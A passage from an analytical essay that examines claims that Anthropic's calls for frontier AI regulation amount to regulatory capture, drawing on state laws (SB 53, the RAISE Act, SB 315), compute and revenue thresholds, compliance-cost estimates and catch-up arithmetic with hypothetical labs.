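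Most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, even though they are the ones a ladder-pulling scheme would benefit. The bill's supporters included Hinton, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. None of the four worked for an AI company, and in a joint letter they called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly for a reason nearly opposite to Little Tech's argument. He thought it was a mistake to regulate only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

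### Sacks against Clark, October 2025

David Sacks became the best-known accuser while he was the White House's "AI czar". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that he first questioned Anthropic's motives on the All-In podcast in May 2025. He called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but thought Anthropic was exaggerating them without evidence and suspected the company had an agenda.

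Five months later, on 14 October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The day before, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. According to Lee's *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025), the essay explained why he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

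Sacks made two of the five claims, that safety was a pretext and that the rules would hurt challengers. Clark's essay was about his fears, so the rules Sacks meant were state laws. The most prominent was California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported and Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. SB 53 is a poor example of a law that hurts start-ups, because its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks had a better case against state laws as a whole, since a start-up that sells across the country may have to follow many different ones. But Anthropic had supported only a few of the many AI bills before state legislatures.

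The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Amodei replied a week later in a public statement, pointing to the exemption in SB 53 and saying that Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of start-ups, so damaging them would make no sense. But a company can want its customers to do well and still hope that none of them becomes a competitor. Amodei also claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

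Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic one of the good guys. Like Sacks, he had interests of his own. He sat on the board of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and was an early backer of OpenAI himself.

LeCun repeated his complaint in November 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a hacking campaign. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had expressed alarm, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Fortune (2025) explains that he saw the warning as a way to push legislators into limiting open-source models.

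### From a "DMV for AI" to "go ahead", summer and autumn 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for mandatory testing, which goes much further than disclosure. By that summer, proposals were also circulating for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks in August calling this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". But a queue for frontier models would delay the leading companies first. It would protect them only if the companies behind them also had to wait, or if examiners let favoured companies through sooner.

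Amodei defended regulation on X that month. He rejected the idea that the only choice is between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He called equating regulation with capture a "Silicon Valley shorthand" and an "overly simplified picture", since many people outside the industry see regulation as a check on corporate power, though he didn't entirely agree with them either.

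Sacks was more conciliatory in one respect when he replied to the September essay, telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces. He argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier by any reasonable measure, whether market share, revenue growth or model capability, and that they themselves claimed their lead was widening. He said he would support a slowdown if what they saw in the laboratory frightened them. He added that a pause might allow a more intelligent debate about regulation than Senator Bernie Sanders was offering with his proposed ban. He also thought China was very unlikely to join any global agreement.

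Sacks complained about METR, a cartel and the companies' motives. He also told the two men to stop pretending that they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability", or evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He wrote that demanding their preferred regulations as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail, and that refusing to slow down without them would point to regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

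The post makes four of the five claims, omitting the one about open-weight models. Its claim about challengers depends on which companies Sacks places at the frontier. If only Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier, a rule that also covers Google, xAI and Meta applies to challengers. Amodei counts more than two frontier companies, as do accusers other than Sacks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI among the frontier companies that the plan would fence in.

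Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered much as Sacks did. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), he told the labs to police themselves without anyone's permission and without a cartel. The former fund manager Ed Dowd spoke of a "House Monopoly" that wanted embedded evaluators and common standards that its open-source rivals would have to meet.

The argument became more specific in October, when an Anthropic draft of a federal bill reached the press. In August, Sacks had called testing before release a terrible idea. On 17 October he disputed which companies the bill should cover, complaining that it treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In the same post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable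 if limited to true frontier companies".

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He agreed the draft could be better, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### The reactions to Part 2

Sacks answered Part 2 on the day it appeared. Amodei had written that Anthropic had never intended to burden smaller companies, and Sacks asked whether he was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for". Sacks wrote that the capture "could not be more obvious", and said the same of the gap between Amodei's "high-minded words and his political operatives' mercenary deeds". He said almost nothing about the five principles. His evidence was the threshold in the October draft, which he said had the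 practical effect of "sweeping in as many smaller models and companies as possible".

OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* also quotes him as writing that a start-up that adapts an open-weight model trained with 10^25 operations "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". The rest of his argument, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises it, is that companies with more money can absorb the costs more easily.

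The word "presumably" matters because Anthropic's June proposal did more than use the same figure of 10^25. A developer also had to have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, The Decoder reported. An ordinary start-up meets neither condition, whatever model it adapts. Sacks's example is therefore wrong if the bill keeps this financial test, but if the bill drops it, he has found a real departure from what Amodei says in public.

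Other critics concentrated on Amodei's motives but disagreed about them. Hot Air reproduces a post that sums up the plan as slowing competitors "enough for Anthropic to stay ahead". Another post on the same page says that Anthropic missed its own schedule and now wants competitors to be "legally required to wait for them to catch up". OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, gives the second explanation and points out that Google had just released Gemini 4, which some reviewers rate above Claude for coding. A company might want a slowdown whether it is ahead or behind, so if the accusation fits both cases equally well, Anthropic's place in the race isn't evidence for it.

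Part 2 also met some of the terms Sacks had set in September, since Anthropic had delayed a training run on its own and Amodei wasn't asking for protection from liability. But Anthropic kept asking for a law, and Sacks considered that enough to support the accusation.

From the left, Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that laws were better than blog posts and that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Sanders already had a bill to do so. The article also acknowledges that Amodei's plan was more detailed and set more explicit limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

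Over three and a half years, the proposals that critics attacked had narrowed from a licence with no stated threshold to duties for companies with very large budgets. Critics still complained about the effect on small companies because they found new ways a narrow rule might reach them: through the open models they build on, a threshold the industry would soon outgrow, or a bill that differed from the essay.

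### Investors and the populist right

Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, make money when the start-ups they invest in grow. A rule that burdened those start-ups or deprived them of cheap open models would directly cost the investors money. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks still held 708 technology investments while he advised the president, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. Y Combinator also backed Brivael Le Pogam's start-up, Argil.

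These investors also back incumbents. Andreessen Horowitz bought shares in OpenAI in 2023 and has also invested in xAI. In August 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group started with more than $100 million in commitments, and it campaigns for a single national framework to replace differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which imposes duties on large developers. An incumbent's president and the firm that popularised "Little Tech" were therefore paying for the same campaign against state rules. Critics of corrosive capture would expect such an alliance more readily than critics of ladder-pulling would. Anthropic has funded a group on the opposing side.

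Writers on the populist right repeat much of the investors' argument and add a distrust of Anthropic's politics. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for Blaze Media, objects to the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff as well as to its "trillion-dollar cartel". PJ Media argues that the company has no lasting advantage over its competitors and wants the government to create one. Its example is Latham & Watkins, a law firm that is reportedly buying its own servers to run open-weight models, and so will pay AI companies less and give them less data. PJ Media also repeats Andreessen's story that Biden officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" under government control. The only witness it quotes is Andreessen, who said he was paraphrasing part of the conversation and who had a financial interest as an investor in start-ups.

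A September column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), makes the financial case in more detail. It estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026, whereas Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. It argues that protection by regulation is the cheapest advantage available to companies with such losses. Karpf mentions that Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters by then, so it was less desperate than the column implies.

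### Open-source advocates

Some defenders of open models believe in them on principle, but the companies behind the campaign also have a commercial reason to promote them. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta, unlike closed developers, was not in the business of selling access to models. Giving models away therefore costs Meta little and puts pressure on the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Townhall's column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose from an approval process. LeCun worked for Meta when he made his accusations in 2023 and has since left to found a start-up. Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies.

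Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train their models, so it benefits when more companies build AI and build it faster. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should develop it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. The two men have also long disagreed about limits on chip exports to China, which Amodei supports and which cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face* (2026), which gives it a more direct interest in open models. But Nvidia also stands to gain from the success of the companies that Huang's allies accuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on its chips and it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

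### Free-market critics

Free-market economists and the writers who draw on them have a less obvious financial stake. They distrust regulation in most industries and treat AI as one more case. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan account, relies on the economist Patrick Newman's history of American meatpacking. The large Chicago packers supported federal inspection because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they kept the Treasury paying for the inspectors, and their smaller competitors had to meet federal requirements too. This history shows that large companies can welcome a rule for selfish reasons. It is less applicable to a rule that covers only frontier developers, because the harm in meatpacking came from extending the rule to small packers.

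The American Conservative offers a closer parallel from the Great Depression. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted a plan for companies with at least 50 employees to keep prices high through trade associations. His ideas later influenced the National Recovery Administration, through which the Roosevelt government let industries draw up their own codes of competition. Swope's plan could still do harm despite exempting small companies, because its purpose was to let the large ones stop competing with each other.

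Jon Decker of American Commitment, a conservative advocacy group, used the phrase "regulatory capture scheme" in a July 2026 Washington Examiner article, *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*. His complaint was a different one, mainly about Anthropic's demand for restrictions on Chinese AI products. He also notes that the government had just placed export controls on Anthropic's own models, over Amodei's protests, which suggests that Anthropic was gaining little from any regulatory capture.

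### Critics on the left

Karpf, a political scientist, shares several of Sacks's suspicions but draws the opposite conclusion, that more government is the remedy. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but he says the proposals in the September plan all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. In his view, Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making its own testing practices compulsory for everyone. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. Hanley and Rao likewise reject the antitrust exemption but propose a way to hold safety talks.

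The fullest warning from this camp came before the pacing essays. In June 2025, Amodei opposed the ban on state AI laws and called instead for a federal transparency standard. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, feared that this alternative would lead Congress to adopt weak disclosure rules written by the industry and stop the states from going further. Their precedent was facial recognition, where technology companies stopped resisting regulation in 2019 and began to say they supported it. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that made audits optional, although many campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology.

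Their prediction was partly right. The bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 included preemption, and thezvi, who supports strict safety rules, judged its federal standard too weak to justify overriding state law. Cimino answered that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the text. Some weeks later, Amodei opposed broad preemption in Part 2.

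## Which companies would the rules cover, and at what cost?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and all three use the same two thresholds. The laws apply only to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that trains only smaller models has no duties under them. The more demanding duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls.

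### The thresholds in law

The definitions of a covered company are nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. SB 1047, the Californian bill that failed in 2024, used training cost instead of revenue. It would also have covered anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a covered model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the duties the bill would have imposed.

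| Law | Size test | Main duties | Penalties | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations; main duties also require revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
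| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| AI Act (European Union) | Over 10^25 operations | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan for the attorney general, ability to shut the model down | Liability for harm or imminent threats to public safety | Never; vetoed 29 September 2024 |

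The state laws require little of developers with less than $500 million in revenue. A developer that releases a model above the compute threshold must publish its web address, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. An ordinary model card, the summary that many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains these items. The developer must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But in all three acts, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so a small developer that never published the required information would break the law but owe no fine under it.

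Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased weights and supervise the use of models inside the company. They write it themselves, and the state can fine them for not following it. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. None of the three acts lets an official stop a model because it is too dangerous, so they are much weaker than the principles Amodei proposed in November.

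New York and Illinois come closest to licensing frontier developers. From January, a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in either state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles the certificates truckers once needed, except that the acts list no grounds for refusing a developer. The daily fine for failing to file is $1,000.

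Lawyers disagree about how well the laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, because the three states cover the same companies but set different deadlines, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. These differences don't matter for a start-up below the compute threshold.

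### Counting the companies

Nobody outside the industry can say exactly how many companies the rules would cover, because most developers of well-known commercial models don't disclose how much computation they used. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) relied on outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. If those figures are right, neither model would have met SB 1047's compute test in 2024, when critics were fighting over it.

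Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have to register in New York. Google, Meta and xAI very probably do too, since they train similar models and easily pass the revenue test. That makes about five companies. Microsoft and Amazon also pass the revenue test, so each would be covered once it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, which it may already have done. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November and must publish the names of the companies that file, which should give the first official count.

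The companies just below the American threshold are harder to name. In 2024, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 to allow an estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or fragment of text, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek may have moved much closer to the threshold since then. Alibaba and France's Mistral are other plausible candidates. Being based abroad wouldn't exempt these companies, because the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains.

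*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Far fewer than 30 companies developed them, because the leading developers each had several. The duties also may not have applied to some of the models, if their developers released them before August 2025 or didn't offer them in Europe.

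### A new laboratory with large compute and little revenue

The hardest case for these laws is a challenger with plenty of money from investors and almost no customers. A hypothetical laboratory, Fenwick, begins training a model in March 2027 and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take nearly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or about $420 million for Fenwick's whole run. Fenwick releases the model in October 2027 and earns $40 million that year and $700 million in 2028.

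- **March 2027.** Fenwick becomes a frontier developer in California as soon as training begins, because the law counts the computation a developer intends to use. New York and Illinois treat it the same way if they have jurisdiction. It must report serious incidents, and California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers.
- **October 2027.** It publishes the short report on its new model. If it sells the model in the European Union, it also takes on the full set of European duties for the largest models, with almost no revenue to pay for them.
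- **January 2029.** Its revenue for 2028 makes it a large developer in all three states at once. It needs a safety framework, sends in risk summaries, and registers in New York and Illinois.
- **April 2029.** Illinois gives it 90 days after it first qualifies before it has to hire an auditor.

The states therefore give Fenwick nearly two years between starting its first large model and taking on the main duties. It would lose that time if a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought control of it, since the law would then combine the two companies' revenues. A minority investment without control wouldn't have this effect.

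SB 1047 would have treated Fenwick more harshly, because the training run alone costs more than $100 million. Anthropic's June proposal might too, because a developer can meet its $1 billion test for research spending without any sales. If Fenwick spent $1.2 billion on research in 2027, it would come under the proposal well before it became a large developer under the state laws. The complaint about challengers is therefore stronger against Anthropic's proposal than against the laws already passed, although a challenger would have to spend $1 billion a year on research to meet that test.

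Under the California and New York acts, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that uses a thousandth of that to fine-tune somebody else's model doesn't qualify. This is true even though the acts count the original training when they measure a modified model, which seems to support Sacks's fear that the start-up would inherit the duties. The Illinois definition is less explicit on this point, and it would be useful to clarify it.

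### The price of compliance

None of the three state acts gives a figure for the cost of compliance. As a rough illustration, a team of twenty people to carry out the duties, at $400,000 each including overheads, would cost $8 million a year. Another $2 million might pay for the Illinois audit and the regulators' fees. These figures are assumptions. Together they come to $10 million, the same amount that Northgate had to pay.

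The shares of revenue are therefore the same as before, 2% at the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for a company of Northgate's size. At the prices above, $10 million is also about 7% of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, and 0.7% of the cost of a run ten times as large. If the true cost were $2 million, all these shares would fall by four-fifths. Even $10 million is too little to stop a company that can pay for frontier training.

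The leading developers also have a small-scale version of the London weavers' advantage. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, and it made that practice compulsory. These companies can comply largely by continuing what they do now, while a newcomer has to build the whole system.

Fees could also take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. New York and Illinois both charge large developers a "pro rata" share of administration costs, but neither act specifies whether shares are equal or based on size. If a regulator spent $10 million a year and divided it equally among five companies, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for the smallest if it earned $500 million a year. Each of the five would pay less if the law covered more companies, which gives incumbents a slight reason to want a lower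 threshold.

The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A company that cared only about money wouldn't spend $10 million a year to avoid one such fine, although it could be fined for several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost it more. People who worry about corrosive capture have a good argument in these low fines. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of New York's law dropped the original proposal's third-party audit and lowered its fines.

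The November principles would cost more than these laws because they add permanent evaluators, government testing and a waiting period. The waiting period would be costly mainly because of the lost time, and how costly would depend on what competitors do in the meantime.

### Drifting thresholds

Many critics accept that today's thresholds cover only the largest companies but expect them to reach ordinary companies later. A fixed number of operations does get cheaper over time. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described 10^26 operations as above the frontier and 10^25 as the frontier itself. That was already slightly out of date, given the two models that Kumar and Manning counted a month later. Hot Air now puts the leading models at about 10^27. In less than two years, California's threshold of 10^26 has gone from the top of the field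 to about a tenth of the largest training runs.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They assumed the computation used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would put 40% of it into training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided this training computation between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expected 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that the number would lie between 103 and 306. The forecast for models above 10^26 was 81, with a range of 45 to 148. They expected each year to add more models than the year before.

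These are counts of models, so they overstate the number of companies. 81 models above 10^26 operations would mean about eight developers if each had released ten by then, or 27 if each had released three. The forecast also includes models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States. But it leaves out companies that modify a large model and may take on duties by doing so.

In the American states, the revenue test exempts small companies from most of the rules even as training gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the price of a chip-hour stayed the same, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $31 million in three years. Many more start-ups could then train a model above 10^26 operations, but cheaper training would not by itself give them $500 million in revenue. Start-ups below that revenue would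 have to file the short report and the incident notices.

The revenue test has a different weakness in that it counts all of a company's revenue, not just its AI revenue. A bank or drug company that spent $31 million training its own general-purpose model would become a large frontier developer. So as computing gets cheaper, the state laws are more likely to cover rich companies outside the AI industry than start-ups within it. The rich companies can afford to comply, but officials would spend time on them that they could have spent on companies at the frontier.

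Europe's threshold has no such protection, and drift is a more serious problem there. The AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 operations, but the burden of proof is on the developer. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can also move the threshold up or down.

In the United States, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois kept this power for themselves, so changing the threshold in any of the three states would take a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. New York's regulator must include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so in its reports from 2029. New York's regulator can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it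 could increase the duties of companies already covered.

Legislators could extend such a law to smaller companies. SB 53 contains a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need "additional legislation". Critics can fairly quote this as evidence that the exemption may not last. But the act also directs the department to keep the definitions focused on frontier models, developers "who are themselves at the frontier" and well-resourced companies. The frontier has moved to about 10^27 operations, so a department that followed those instructions would have reason to recommend a higher threshold.

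So far the states have tended to narrow the main duties. The RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments she signed in March brought it into line with California's law. The change freed Fenwick and companies like it from the main duties. No state has lowered the compute threshold below 10^26, but the record covers only two years, and Anthropic's draft federal bill uses 10^25.

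A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models from drifting. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and in their median forecast it covered 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer's status would depend on a competitor's training run, which may be secret. California's department has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. A fixed threshold is easier for a company to predict, but outsiders would find it hard to check who meets either kind while companies keep their figures to themselves.

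*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that governments be able to change both what a threshold measures and its numerical cutoff. That would allow the capability thresholds Anthropic wants, but would also make it harder for a small company to know how long its exemption will last.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

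Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large one.

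DeepSeek's models partly support the first part of this argument. Bommasani and colleagues listed R1 among the notable frontier models of March 2025, but it was built on V3, which took about a thirtieth of the computation that would bring a model under California's law. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold can become too lax as the models just below it become more capable. It can also become too strict at the same time, because more companies cross it each year.

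Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test exempts companies like Fenwick from most of the duties. He had evidently come to accept regulating only the largest models, at least in a law that mainly requires disclosure. A badly placed threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in one that requires a shutdown switch and creates new liability.

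The argument for starting with the largest models is that new dangers should usually appear in them first, so testing them would give some warning before cheaper models catch up. This argument is weaker for specialised models, since even a small model trained on biological data might be dangerous. President Biden's 2023 order addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

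Lawmakers can't fully answer the objection in Newsom's veto message and also satisfy the defenders of small companies, because a rule that covered every dangerous model would sometimes bind a small developer. Lawmakers could limit the burden by testing models for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, and imposing duties only on developers whose models fail. But somebody would still have to test models from developers who are otherwise exempt.

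## Would frontier-only rules protect the leaders or help rivals catch up?

A rule that slows only the leading developers should help those behind them catch up, which is the opposite of ladder-pulling. This argument is strongest for the waiting period, which delays the leaders, and weaker for audits and reports, which mainly cost money that a frontier company can easily spare.

### The catch-up calculation

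Suppose that Northgate, the hypothetical company with $20 billion in revenue, leads the field, and that Fenwick, the new laboratory with rich investors and few customers, is 120 days behind. A law imposes a waiting period of d days on each new Northgate model and exempts Fenwick. Each wait delays Northgate's next model by the same d days. Fenwick's speed doesn't depend on Northgate's, and Fenwick keeps improving its models as fast as Northgate did before the law. After n generations, the gap is 120 − n × d days.

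| Northgate's delay | Gap after one generation | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks, once | 78 days | 78 days | 78 days |
| 14 days per generation | 106 days | 92 days | 78 days |
| 60 days per generation | 60 days | none | Fenwick leads by 60 days |
| 90 days per generation | 30 days | Fenwick leads by 60 days | Fenwick leads by 150 days |

Anthropic's own postponement is six weeks long, its trial is 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to impose waits of 60 to 90 days. If Northgate had already lost six weeks when the 60-day waits began, its lead would fall to 18 days after one generation, and Fenwick would be 42 days ahead after two. Without that six-week loss, a challenger that started seven months (210 days) behind would still trail by 30 days after three 60-day waits, but would lead by 60 days after three 90-day waits.

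The table exaggerates the effect, because Northgate would keep working during a wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which estimates when AI might reach superintelligence, or abilities far beyond those of people. A 60-day wait delayed that date by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the last AI model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

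If the law bound only Northgate, a 126-day wait would be just long enough for Fenwick to close its four-month gap, but catching up would take until superintelligence instead of two generations. With a 14-day wait, Fenwick would still reach superintelligence 83 days after Northgate. These dates depend on guesses about an event that has never happened, so they are much less reliable than the reason Gould and Bostock give for the short delays.

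The effect also depends on what counts as a new generation. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn, and that the last scored only one point more than its predecessor on the firm's index of model intelligence. If every such release started a 60-day wait, the waits would overlap, and Google's researchers would always be working with a model about two months old. If only large advances counted, a company could try to split one into several small releases.

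### How far apart the developers are

Both starting gaps come from measurements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

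Lags in months are less precise than they look. Epoch AI also gives the open-weight gap as 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. It calculates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points would take nearly seven months, not four. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at irregular intervals. The lag therefore depends on whether one compares a follower with the nearest frontier model above it, the nearest one below it, or a line fitted through all the frontier models.

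Some test scores suggest that China has nearly caught up with the US. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench, and Anthropic's best model had scored 83.4. But a 3% difference on one test doesn't show how many months behind China is, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

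Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes the opposite trend in late November. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. According to Tom's Hardware, the lag could grow to nine months, partly because Washington has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad. Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which may account for part of the widening gap.

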